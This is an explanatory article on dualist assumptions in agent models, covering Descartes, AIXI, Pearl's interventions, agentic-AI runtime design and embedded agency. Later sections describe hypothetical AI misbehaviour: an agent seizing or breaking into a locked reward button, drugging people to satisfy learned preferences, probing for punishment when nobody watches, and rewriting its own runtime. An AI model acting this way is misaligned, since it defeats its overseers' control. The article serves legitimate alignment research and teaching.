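# Dualist assumptions about mind and matter, and reasoning about adaptive physical systems

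## Mind, matter and the models that keep them apart

Dualist assumptions about mind and matter are ways of describing a thinking or choosing system as though it were separate from the physical world in which it acts. They are named after metaphysical dualism, the claim that mind and matter are two different kinds of thing. René Descartes gave this claim its best-known form in 1641. Few philosophers or scientists now accept it, but in decision theory, the theory of artificial intelligence and everyday talk about computers, people who take minds to be wholly physical still describe an agent and a world as separate things connected by a channel. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it is for a system to have goals and act on them, study whether this separation does any harm. The question is harder to answer for physical systems that change their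 behaviour in response to what happens to them.

### Descartes' argument and Elisabeth's objection

In the *Sixth Meditation*, Descartes argued from what he could conceive to what exists. He held that God could have created anything he clearly and distinctly understood, just as he understood it. So if he could clearly and distinctly understand one thing apart from another, God at least could separate them, and they were therefore distinct. He had a clear idea of himself as something that thinks and takes up no space, and a distinct idea of body as something that takes up space and does not think. He concluded that he was really distinct from his body and could exist without it. He also argued that he could divide any body in thought but could find no parts in his mind, since losing a foot takes nothing away from the mind, and the same mind wills, understands and perceives.

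The weak point in Descartes's argument is the step from conceiving of mind without body to concluding that mind can exist without body. Someone who knows no chemistry can think of water without thinking of hydrogen, yet no power could produce water without hydrogen. A defender of Descartes can reply that this idea of water is not clear and distinct, but then the argument depends on Descartes's idea of himself being complete.

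Descartes thought that mind and body are "intermingled" and form a unit, so the mind is not in the body as a pilot is in a ship. His evidence was that a person feels pain when the body is injured, whereas a sailor learns by looking that something in his ship is broken.

Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia, who lived in exile in The Hague, wrote to Descartes in May 1643 to ask how an immaterial mind could move a body. How a thing moves, she wrote, depends on how hard it is pushed, the manner of the push, or the surface and shape of whatever pushes it. Pushing requires contact, and anything with a shape must have extension, the property of occupying space. Descartes had denied that the soul has extension, and she could not see how an immaterial thing could touch anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Elisabeth, Princess of Bohemia*, they corresponded until Descartes died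 in early 1650. Jonathan Bennett put much of the exchange into modern English in the *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2017).

Descartes replied that Elisabeth was explaining the soul with ideas that fit only bodies. People easily accept that a rock's weight moves it downwards without imagining the weight as a hand pressing on the rock, and he argued that the same idea, properly used, applies to soul and body. Elisabeth was not persuaded. Descartes himself held that weight is nothing distinct from the heavy body, so she objected that a mistaken idea of weight could hardly show that an immaterial thing can push. She wrote that she would find it easier to concede matter and extension to the soul. She also questioned how the body could affect the soul, since a soul that can exist without the body, and that has learned to reason well, can lose its reason to some vapour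 in that body. In his next letter, Descartes conceded that the human mind cannot clearly conceive its distinctness from the body and its union with the body at the same time, because it would have to conceive mind and body as two things and as one.

### The causal closure of the physical

Elisabeth's physics soon became outdated, which helped the dualists for a while. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) begins its history with the mechanical philosophers of the early seventeenth century, who held that all action is impact between particles. Leibniz saw that on this view no immaterial mind can move anything. Newtonian physics then allowed forces that act without impact, and early Newtonians counted mental and vital forces among them. The conservation of energy, which physicists accepted in the middle of the nineteenth century, still allowed mental forces so long as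 they obeyed strict laws. But physiologists who studied nerve cells in the twentieth century found no effects that required a force absent from the rest of nature, so by mid-century only a minority still believed in special mental forces. Most philosophers came to accept the causal closure, or completeness, of the physical, the doctrine that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.

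The modern form of Elisabeth's objection rests on closure rather than on a premise about pushing. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* takes its version of the argument from the philosopher David Papineau. Every physical event has a complete physical cause, which either suffices for the event or fixes its chances. Mental events have physical effects, as when a person decides to wave and an arm goes up. These effects do not all have two independent causes, each enough by itself. The mental cause of the wave is therefore not separate from the physical cause. The first premise includes chances because some people look for a gap in quantum mechanics where the mind could act. A mind that made a difference of its own would have to change chances that physical circumstances had already fixed.

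Some philosophers dispute these premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) discusses Lynne Rudder Baker, who would rather give up closure than the ordinary explanations that cite beliefs and desires, and Eugene Mills, who accepts that behaviour has both a mental and a physical cause, each sufficient. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* raises the possibility that fundamental physics contains no causation for the first premise to describe. Closure is an unproven empirical generalisation with a strong record. It counts against a mind that makes an independent difference to the body, but it does not restrict how anyone draws a diagram of an agent.

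### Dualism in the model and dualism in the world

A convinced materialist can therefore still write the agent outside the world, and the usual definitions make this the natural thing to do. An *agent*, in the textbook wording of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that von Csefalvay (2025) quotes in *Between the motion and the act*, is "an entity that perceives its environment through sensors and acts upon it through actuators". The *environment* is everything that the model puts outside the agent. At each step t the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment sends back a *percept* eₜ, usually an observation together with a reward, a number that the agent tries to make large over time. A *policy* π is the rule that gives the agent's action for each history of actions and percepts:

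aₜ = π(a₁e₁ a₂e₂ … aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁)

The environment has its own rule, μ, which gives the probability of each percept eₜ for any history and latest action. The *boundary* is the model's dividing line between agent and environment, which many writers call the Cartesian boundary.

In a *dualist model*, the agent is separate from its environment, and the two interact only through actions and percepts. Nothing in the environment (μ) can damage, copy, read or slow down the agent (π). In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", including AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. The Alignment Forum's *Embedded Agency*, a reference page on a site for AI alignment research, makes the same criticism of Bayesian reasoning, which it says tacitly separates the reasoner from the things the reasoner has beliefs about.

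In his *First Meditation*, Descartes imagined a demon who deceives him with the appearance of a world and a body when neither exists, and he held that his thoughts would be the same as they are now. A dualist model has exactly the same property, since its agent would act as before if μ were replaced with any other environment that sent the same percepts. Farkas, in *The Boundaries of the Mind*, points out that Descartes was still agnostic at that point about whether a mind can exist without a body. He described a self-contained mind before he argued that mind is a separate substance, so it is no surprise that people can accept the first idea without the second.

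In another respect these models are more dualist than Descartes was. He denied that the mind is in the body merely as a sailor is in a ship, but the agent in these models is like that sailor. If the model includes the agent's own machinery at all, it places it on the environment's side of the boundary, and the agent learns of damage to it through one more percept. Dualists about minds have also found it hard to explain what ties each of two exactly similar immaterial minds to its own body when the bodies are exactly similar too. Location can't explain it, because such minds have none. In a model, the author simply stipulates which body each agent is connected to.

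In *Mind outside Brain*, Heylighen and Beigi (2018) doubt that people separate their models from their metaphysics as well as they suppose. They write that few academics still believe in an immaterial soul, but that most retain what Daniel Dennett called "Cartesian materialism". They explain this as the assumption that a mind consists of brain matter yet has an autonomous agency that sets it apart from the rest of the world. They do not support this claim with a survey. If they are right, though, a dualist model is sometimes more than a convenience, because its author no longer notices that it leaves anything out.

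### Three separations

The model that separates agent from environment has two features that come from Descartes, a self-contained decision-maker and a fixed point of contact between it and the world outside. For Descartes, this point was the pineal gland in the brain. In Farkas's summary, the gland takes on a distinctive state for each type of sensation and causes the mind to have that sensation. In the model, the point of contact is a list of permitted percepts and actions. The model omits Descartes's immaterial substance, and also the intermingling of mind and body that he insisted on.

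Software and hardware make a second pair. The *substrate* of a process is the physical material and machinery in which it takes place, and substrate independence is the claim that what matters about the process stays the same whatever it runs on. This resembles Descartes's idea that a mind could exist without its body, but a program still needs some machine, and it has parts, which he denied of the mind. Physicalists have their own reasons for a similar view. A human being, some other form of life and an android might all think about the square root of two, even if their brains shared no significant physical property. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) attacks the extension of this idea to experience, the hypothesis that consciousness arises from abstract causal structure regardless of the substrate. Some critics call such views computational dualism. In *High Actuation Spaces*,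 the alignment researcher Sahil objects to the word "independence". Money has passed from cows to coins to credit cards to cryptocurrency, on a thinner substrate each time, but he argues that it would be a mistake to infer that it will one day have none. In his view, the number of substrates that can serve increases.

The third separation, of simulation from reality, is based on the demon's sealed world of appearances. It does not require the demon's most radical possibility, that there is no physical world, since whatever happens in a simulation happens in a machine. Sahil's slogan is "Simulations are not boxes". A player who wears a headset and presses a button has pressed a real button, and the game is a set of events in the hardware the player is touching. He grants that physical and informational barriers exist, and that a picture of a sandwich differs from a sandwich. He says a person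 can eat the picture but would not be nourished by it, and he considers this an ordinary difference in properties, like that between water and ice, rather than a gap between two orders of being.

Rejecting one of these separations does not require rejecting the others. Lerchner rejects the second because he denies that consciousness is independent of its substrate. For the same reason, he insists on a version of the third, a firm distinction between simulating consciousness and having it.

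### From a stone to a software agent

Many things are responsive, but an *adaptive system* is a physical system that changes how it responds based on the results of its past responses.

A stone's state changes when the sun warms it or someone kicks it, but Heylighen and Beigi call inert matter "insensitive" because it does not respond to specific conditions with specific actions. One could write a policy for a stone, but it would predict nothing beyond what the stone's mass, shape and temperature already predict. The stone's edge is easy to find, and no question about agency depends on where it is.

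A thermostat does have a policy worth writing down, which Heylighen and Beigi give as a single rule: if the temperature is below 21 degrees, switch on the heating. The result comes back as the next reading, and this feedback loop pulls the room towards a set state after a disturbance, which is why they credit simple systems with rudimentary goals. But the thermostat does not adapt, because its rule never changes with the results. If it fails to heat a draughty room today, it will fail in the same way tomorrow, until someone turns the dial. Its boundary is a little less obvious than the stone's, because an engineer could count the boiler as part of the control system or as part of the house, but the choice changes no prediction.

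The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims up a sugar gradient by alternating straight runs with random tumbles, tumbling less often while the concentration is rising. Its receptors also adjust to the background level, so its response to a given concentration can depend on where it has just been, which in turn depends on how it swam. The cell is adaptive in a modest sense, since its sensitivity shifts within minutes but the rule for shifting it changes mainly over generations. The membrane gives a model a clear place to separate the cell from its environment, but the cell builds and repairs the membrane from what it takes in, so the boundary is partly a product of the behaviour that the model assigns to the cell.

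The next example is a circuit whose connections grow stronger or weaker according to how far its last output was from the target, so the policy itself changes with results. The casing shows where the device ends, but it is now hard to say whether two things belong to the agent or to its environment. One is the component that measures the error. The agent evaluates its own output if this component is inside it, while the evaluation is a percept if the component is outside. The other is the policy, which consists of the physical condition of the connections. If heat alters a connection, it alters the rule by which the circuit acts, and a model in which only percepts cross the boundary cannot represent that event.

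A software agent that uses tools combines a language model, first trained to predict text, with an ordinary program called the runtime. In the loop that *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the runtime assembles a text containing the user's goal, the available tools and earlier results. The model writes a request, for instance for a web search, and the runtime parses the request, executes it and adds the result to the text. The cycle repeats until a stopping condition is met. During a task, results mainly change this text and any stored memory, while the trained model typically stays fixed until its developers train it again. The paper calls the interface between model and runtime the "Cartesian cut", using the term to label where control lies, "not as a metaphysical claim".

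This interface is the cleanest on the ladder, a stream of symbols that a developer can log, but it is still hard to say where the agent ends, because memory, permissions, retries and the decision to stop all sit in the runtime. The same model can behave reliably or erratically depending on how the runtime words its prompts and stores its memory. Reliability is therefore a property of the model and runtime together, and a test of the model in one runtime may mislead someone who deploys it in another. If the runtime also lets the model rewrite its memory files or the runtime's own code, then part of what determines the agent's next action is in the environment, where the agent can change it.

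### Four positions

Theorists have drawn four conclusions from cases like these. Some hold that the separation is a sound modelling assumption, because every model leaves something out and leaving this out makes choice tractable. Others, including Demski and Garrabrant, hold that theorists must model an agent as part of its environment, as a physical system that reasons about itself as a physical system. A third group holds that agent and environment define each other, so neither can be fully described without the other. Sahil holds that dualist habits do more harm as matter becomes more responsive. He calls conditions "high actuation" when things can change very quickly and with very little effort, though never with none.

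They differ on four questions: whether a theory of rational choice needs the separation, whether people discover or choose an agent's boundary, whether anyone can describe a mind apart from its hardware, and what adaptive systems have done in practice to the boundaries people drew around them.

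## The case for treating an agent as separate from its environment

Dualist models are standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy from rewards. Their defenders can accept that no real machine is separate from its environment and still argue that nobody knows how to state the problem of choosing actions as precisely without assuming that separation.

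### The reinforcement-learning loop

The Markov decision process is the most common version of the cycle of actions and percepts. In it, the agent observes the environment's current state before each action. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on that state and the action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. The agent's goal is to maximize the total reward rather than just the next one, so a chess program rewarded only for winning can learn to sacrifice a piece when doing so helps it win.

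A standard example is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go back to its charger. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the reward is −3. In a real robot, the learning program would stop when the battery died. In the model, the agent receives the −3 reward, the next state is "high", and the agent makes its next choice as usual.

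In this model, the robot's battery, wheels and arm are part of the environment. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it, so the boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control. A controller can choose the voltage it sends to a motor, but friction, load and wear help determine whether the arm moves. Motors, joints and sensors are therefore part of the environment, as are an animal's muscles and skeleton. The boundary does not mark the limit of the agent's knowledge, since a person can know exactly how a Rubik's Cube works and still be unable to solve it.

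The rule also places the calculation of reward outside the agent, even when a circuit inside the robot's body performs it. The reward defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task.

Sutton and Barto let the boundary between agent and environment depend on the purpose of the model. A driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, twitches of the muscles, or choices of where to go. One robot can contain several agents, and a high-level agent's decisions form part of the state that a lower-level agent observes. So people who follow the rule are not claiming to have found where a mind ends. Taken strictly, the rule leaves only the selection of an action inside the boundary, because any physical component can fail, including the chip that runs the policy.

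### Hutter's AIXI

The designer of the can-collecting robot knows in advance which states are possible. AIXI is an agent for cases where the designer knows only that some computer program could produce the environment's behaviour. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on another for the agent to read. Each machine also has work tapes for its own calculations, which Hutter describes as "mutually inaccessible". This makes the boundary between them exact, since the environment cannot write on the agent's work tapes.

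For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, the action at step t is

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

where

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ

The symbol in brackets after each operator shows what that operator ranges over, and rₜ is the reward in the percept eₜ. The formula is easiest to read from the end.

- **U and q.** U is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment, and U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the series of percepts that q produces in response to a series of actions.
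- **2^(−ℓ(q)).** This is the weight of a program whose length is ℓ(q) bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for more. The lengths depend on the choice of U.
- **Σ(q).** The sum includes only programs that reproduce every percept so far. AIXI learns by elimination, since a program that gets one percept wrong drops out for good. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because Hutter represents them as mixtures of programs without noise.
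- **[rₜ + … + rₘ].** This is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- **max and Σ(e).** The agent takes the best action at each step and averages over the percepts that might follow. The two operations alternate because a later action can depend on the percepts that come before it.
- **arg max.** This returns the best action itself, where max would return its value.

Suppose only two programs still fit the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits long, and one step remains. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each by their sum, 5/32, gives 0.8 and 0.2 without changing which action is best.

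| | Weight | Reward for going left | Reward for going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit program | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5-bit program | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The agent goes left. Suppose it has another step after all, and that going left brought a reward of 0. The 3-bit program predicted 0.6, so it is ruled out, and the 5-bit program gets all the weight. Left is now worth 0 and right is worth 1, so the agent goes right.

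In this example, either action would have shown which program was correct. If the 5-bit program also gave a reward of 0.6 for going left, the agent would learn nothing by going left. Going right would then give an average reward of 0.36, which is 0.24 less than going left. However, there is a 0.2 chance that the 5-bit program is correct, in which case the agent could keep going right and gain an extra 0.4 at every later step. This adds an average of 0.08 per later step. Three later steps would make up for the initial loss and a fourth would produce a net gain, so an agent with five steps to live tries right at once. AIXI therefore needs no separate instruction to explore. If the longer program had 13 bits, its weight would fall to 1/1,025, and the agent would try right only if more than 1,023 steps remained afterwards.

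### Where the formula needs the separation

To compare left with right, the agent needs a value for each, although it will take only one. U(q, a₁…aₘ) supplies both values because q is a function that accepts any series of actions, including those the agent will never perform. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game turns any series of button presses into a series of pictures, and Alexei can compare one series of presses with another because he is outside the game. If q contained the agent, q would also produce the agent's action, and it would no longer be clear what an alternative action meant.

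Planning several steps ahead also requires that nothing can overwrite the policy. The calculation for today's action contains a max for every later action, so it assumes that the same maximiser will choose those actions too. If going right could damage or reprogram the agent, the value of going right would depend on what the altered agent did next, which the formula has no term for. The model of the can-collecting robot makes the same assumption, because the robot goes back to work with the same policy after its battery dies.

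Finally, AIXI never has to represent itself. It is uncertain only about which program is the environment. Those programs are all computable, whereas AIXI is only "limit-computable", which means that a computer could approximate its choices better and better without ever knowing that it had reached them. AIXI is therefore not among the hypotheses it considers. This causes no problem within the model, because the true environment is a program and does not contain AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes AIXI as "embedded" in its environment, by which he means that the agent interacts with an environment it does not know, not that the environment contains the agent's machinery. He leaves open whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of its own algorithm. A physical AIXI would have problems on all three counts, and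 Demski and Garrabrant's criticism starts from these problems.

### What theorists can prove about a separate agent

If the agent knows the environment's rule μ, finding the best policy is trivial in principle. With finitely many actions, percepts and steps, there are finitely many policies, and the agent can evaluate them all. The interesting theorems concern an unknown μ. Ray Solomonoff showed that predictions weighted by program length converge on the true probabilities if the source of the data is computable. Hutter extended the method from prediction to action and reports that AIXI learns the correct predictive model. This guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes, so an agent that always goes left can predict the rewards for going left perfectly without ever finding out what is on the right.

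Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But he and Jan Leike showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of environments that AIXI considers. For example, any policy that does better than always going left in some environment must at some point go right. The class is so large that it contains an environment that rewards going left at that point and punishes going right. No policy can therefore do better than always going left in one environment without doing worse in another, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that ignores its percepts.

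Hutter proved that a variant of AIXI is "self-optimizing", meaning that its accumulated reward eventually matches what a fully informed agent could obtain. Researchers also conjectured that AIXI itself would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), this is false, because some choices of weights prevent AIXI from ever converging on optimal behaviour. As the 13-bit program shows, an agent that gives too little weight to the true hypothesis may never try the action that would reveal it. Adding exploration reduces the problem, as in Thompson sampling, where the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were true. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter had already allowed that one might regard AIXI as optimal by construction,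 because it maximises expected reward given its weights.

So the theorems about AIXI are weaker than the phrase "universally optimal agent" suggests. The failures come from the choice of weights and from the reward an agent gives up by exploring. The separation did not cause these problems, since an agent inside its environment would face them too. It made the claims exact enough for Leike and Hutter to refute some of them. Demski and Garrabrant, who favor the other side, concede that AIXI makes them feel they really understand how an agent like Alexei works, and they want the same kind of understanding of an agent that is part of its world.

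AIXI also led to programs that run. Hutter's first computable version, AIXItl, considers only policies of at most l bits that take at most t units of time per step. Its computing time grows as t · 2ˡ, so it is still far too slow to use. A later approximation called MC-AIXI-CTW learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without receiving the rules. The separation between agent and environment is very nearly true in these games, because nothing on the board or screen can damage the program playing them.

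### Interventions and the rest of the universe

The separation can also be defended without relying on AIXI. Choosing means comparing what would happen after different actions, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that such comparisons need something outside the model. His lecture *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, printed as the epilogue to his book *Causality* (2009), treats an intervention as surgery on a set of equations.

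Suppose a device has two parts, one that doubles its input, so that Y = 2X, and one that adds one, so that Z = Y + 1. If an engineer sets Y to 0 by hand, the doubling part no longer determines Y. Pearl replaces that part's equation with Y = 0, which gives Z = 1 and leaves X unchanged. The original equations can also be written as Y = Z − 1 and X = Y/2. The same values of X, Y and Z satisfy them, but they describe a device in which the signal runs from Z through Y to X. Setting Y to 0 in this device makes X equal to 0 and leaves Z unchanged. Because the two pairs of equations are algebraically equivalent, the engineer needs a diagram of which part sets which quantity to know which equation to replace.

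Pearl uses this to answer Bertrand Russell, who argued in 1913 that advanced sciences have no use for the word "cause", since the laws of physics run equally well in both directions. Pearl replies that people who compare "A causes B" with "B causes A" are comparing two models, each with a different equation removed. He imagines Russell objecting that there is only one world and one complete set of equations. Pearl accepts this, writing that if the model includes the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since the manipulator and the manipulated are no longer distinct. Scientists avoid this problem by choosing a piece of the universe to study and treating the rest as background.

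He illustrates the point with a drawing by Descartes in which light from an object enters a person's eye and the person's hand moves. The whole system consists of particles that obey a symmetric equation. If an investigator studies only the object, the hand's movement causes the light ray to change its angle, but if the investigator studies only the brain, the light ray causes the hand to move.

An agent deciding between left and right is like the engineer who sets Y by hand. It replaces whatever would otherwise determine its action with "left", works out the consequences, and then does the same with "right". AIXI's max over actions is a series of such replacements. If Pearl is right, these replacements are impossible in a model that includes everything, including whatever determines the agent's choice.

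This argument supports drawing a line between agent and environment, but the line can move. In Pearl's example of taxation, governments set tax rates partly in response to the economy, so economists treat the rate as internal when fitting the model to past data. When they compare two tax policies, they remove the economy's influence on the rate and treat the rate as set from outside. An agent could similarly treat itself as part of the world in general and place only its present decision outside.

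Pearl's later work also weakens the link between causes and interventions. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, he describes manipulations as merely a convenient way to study nature and holds that causal relations exist independently of them. On this account, a variable is causal because it can respond to changes in other variables. A model of the whole universe might then still contain causes, even though nothing outside the universe could intervene.

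### The separation as an engineering choice

AIXI's boundary is an assumption, but engineers can also build a separation into a machine and make it stronger or weaker. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* calls systems "Cartesian agents" when a narrow interface joins a language model to its runtime, without implying anything about minds, and weighs the design's benefits and drawbacks. If the model alone counts as the agent, the runtime is part of its environment under Sutton and Barto's rule, because the model cannot change the runtime at will.

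The design saves a great deal of learning by trial and error. Text and code record the work of people who had already solved problems and corrected their mistakes, so a model trained on these records starts with a good idea of how to break a task into steps. The design is also modular. A model can write a calculation as code and leave the arithmetic to an ordinary interpreter, or answer a question from web pages that a reader can check. Because every action passes through the interface in readable form, developers can inspect it, restrict the available tools or run the code in isolation without retraining the model.

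One drawback is that the agent is sensitive to its wrapper, the prompts, formats and rules that the runtime puts around the model. A badly designed wrapper can hide the model's ability, so a small repair can unexpectedly produce a large improvement in a system that developers had already tested. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, cites SWE-agent as direct evidence that interfaces matter. SWE-agent gives a language model special commands for moving around a code repository, editing files and running tests. In the original study, it solved 12.5% of the problems in a software repair benchmark at the first attempt. Later systems have scored far higher, and the score alone does not show how much of the result came from the interface rather than the model.

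The other main drawback is that the interface between the model and the runtime is a bottleneck. In a brain, signals about arousal, bodily state and movement errors continuously reach the circuits that select actions. In a Cartesian agent, the model's uncertainty affects the runtime only if the model expresses it in symbols and a designer has built the runtime to use them. Designers therefore must know in advance which variables matter for stable control, and neuroscientists have only partly worked this out for brains. The interface can also look more transparent than it is, because the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its output.

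*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* sets out three design pathways, which differ in where control lies.

| Pathway | Where control lies | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Mostly with people, institutions and strict runtime rules | Help with planning and checking without independent action | People may trust bad advice or stop supervising |
| Cartesian agents | Shared between the model and the runtime | Rapid progress through tools, and an interface that developers can inspect | Sensitivity to the wrapper, the bottleneck, and errors that compound over long tasks |
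| Integrated agents | Mostly inside the learned system | Better adaptation where feedback is rich | Harder to constrain and audit |

A bounded service keeps the agent most separate from its environment, since people decide whether to act on the model's output. But its advice can still influence what they do, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that having a takeover button doesn't prove people have effective control. An integrated agent learns from the consequences of its actions how to manage its memory, when to stop and how to recover from a mistake. It depends less on a wrapper, but people can check or block fewer of its decisions.

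The paper predicts that Cartesian agents will drift towards integration unless someone deliberately resists it. When developers train a model on the results of whole tasks with tools, the model can learn to make decisions that the runtime used to make. The interface may look the same but control less of what the agent does. The paper does not recommend a single pathway. If Cartesian agents can carry out long tasks reliably regardless of the wrapper's details, there will be less pressure to integrate. If researchers find constraints and audits that keep pace with integrated agents, developers will lose less oversight by giving up the separation.

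## The case for treating an agent as part of its environment

No machine is as separate from its environment as a dualist model makes it. A program that plays noughts and crosses runs on a chip, the chip needs electricity, and anyone in the room can unplug it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant argue that theorists can't deal with such facts by adding corrections to the dualist model, because its central ideas, such as choosing the best action, become unclear for an *embedded agent*, which is a physical part of its environment, smaller than it and made of the same stuff. They survey what is missing from a theory of such agents but don't offer a finished one, and the Alignment Forum's page of the same name still describes the subject as not fully formalised.

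### Alexei and Emmy

Alexei, the video-game player who stands for AIXI, can hold in his head the whole of every game he might be playing. He may not know which one he is playing, but he always knows how each would respond to any button presses. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She differs from Alexei in four ways, and Demski and Garrabrant connect each difference with a research problem.

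Emmy has no controller, so she cannot compare one input with another as Alexei does. Her choice is another event in her world, and she will make only one of the choices she is considering. The problem of *decision theory* is to say what it means for that choice to be better than the others. This problem arises even in a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, if the agent can work out in advance which one it will take.

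Emmy is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store a detailed model of it, and any model she stores is part of the world it describes. This is the problem of *embedded world-models*. Suppose someone has to draw an accurate map of a road that is still under construction, and the builders will read the map and build the road to prove it wrong. More careful surveying will not help, because the map helps determine where the road goes.

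Emmy can improve herself or build a more capable successor, and she needs the result to keep her goals. Demski and Garrabrant call this problem *robust delegation*, and they count an agent's future self as a successor. In their example, programmers press a reward button whenever AIXI does something they like. A capable agent could get more reward by seizing the button than by working out what the programmers want, and if they locked the button in a box, the agent would have a reason to break in. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that judges the expected outcome of each plan by its present standard of value, so a plan to tamper with that standard scores badly. But someone still has to supply the right standard. If the agent learns the standard from people's preferences, it may find that the easiest way to satisfy them is to give people a drug that makes them want only the drug.

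Finally, Emmy is made of parts, and the parts can work against her. An agent that builds houses might assign the stairs to a component that optimizes only the stairs. *Subsystem alignment* is the problem of making such components "point back" to the main goal. It is harder when nobody designed the component. For example, evolution selected organisms for reproduction, but it produced people who want other things, including some who understand evolution and manipulate it.

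The four differences depend on one another. Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts. The world is much larger than she is, so it may contain copies of her, which would make it unclear where her outputs go.

### Earlier names for the problem

Demski and Garrabrant wrote their paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers had called the subject "naturalized agency". They changed the name because computer scientists kept asking what "naturalized" meant. Older forum posts draw the same contrast by criticizing "Cartesian" agents. Arbital's *Cartesian agent*, a page in an online reference work, contrasts such an agent with a human being, who is a collection of atoms like any other. Eating certain mushrooms changes how a person thinks, and an anvil dropped on the head ends the thinking. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* classes both as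 violations of the boundary, since neither effect is a percept or an action.

A commenter on *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, a forum post from the same debate, anticipates most of Emmy's difficulties. The commenter asks how an agent can use a model smaller than the world it represents, how it can modify itself when it is made of parts, and how it can update its beliefs when what counts as its senses isn't fixed in advance.

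### The anvil

Suppose a robot running AIXI is in a laboratory with an anvil. Dropping the anvil on its own hardware would end its percepts. But AIXI evaluates this action as if its percepts would continue afterward, so it drops the anvil if it predicts enough reward or information from them.

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) tests possible repairs in an imaginary dialogue. Xia defends AIXI, and Rob B presents Bensinger's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments. When Xia asks what AIXI would expect after the impact, Rob B guesses that it would expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it had noticed that its camera lens sometimes gets gritty, it might even expect a clearer view once the camera was gone.

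Xia first suggests attaching a scanner that reads the machine's own transistors, so that AIXI can learn about its hardware. Rob B accepts that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's output, but says its formula would still assume that the same calculation, with its memories intact, will produce its future actions, whatever the scanner showed. Xia then proposes punishing AIXI as it approaches anything dangerous. Rob B answers that this would teach AIXI what its programmers think is dangerous. AIXI would also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button that triggers them, and a good Bayesian would test what happens at a cliff edge when nobody is there.

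A reader of the post objected that humans make the same mistake, since his children would have killed or maimed themselves by now if their parents had not watched them. Bensinger agreed that the right kind of self-model might not be enough, since an agent also needs plenty of representative data. He added that if AIXI could start without a concept of death and eventually develop one, his criticism would be "very wrong".

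Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found such a conception already present in AIXI's mathematics. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture print a few percepts and then never print another. They still carry weight, so the probabilities that AIXI gives to all the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. If ν is a rule of this kind, the shortfall at step t is

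L = 1 − Σ(eₜ) ν(eₜ | history, aₜ)

If ν assigns a probability of 0.5 to one percept and 0.3 to the only other percept, then L is 0.2. Martin and colleagues interpret this as a 20% chance that the agent dies at this step. This interpretation fits the model because a policy needs the latest percept to choose the next action, so the cycle stops without one.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises expected reward treats this kind of death as a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step. The sum over percepts omits the missing probability, which therefore adds nothing to the expected reward. Whether the agent avoids death then depends on how the designer sets the rewards. Suppose a safe action will bring 0.5 at each of ten steps, while another action brings certain death. The totals are 5 and 0, so the agent stays alive. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the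 totals become −5 and 0, and the agent chooses death. In an ordinary model, in which probabilities add up to 1, subtracting the same amount from every reward would not change which policy is best. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard, by building an agent that would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, though they acknowledge that such an agent would also be a hazard.

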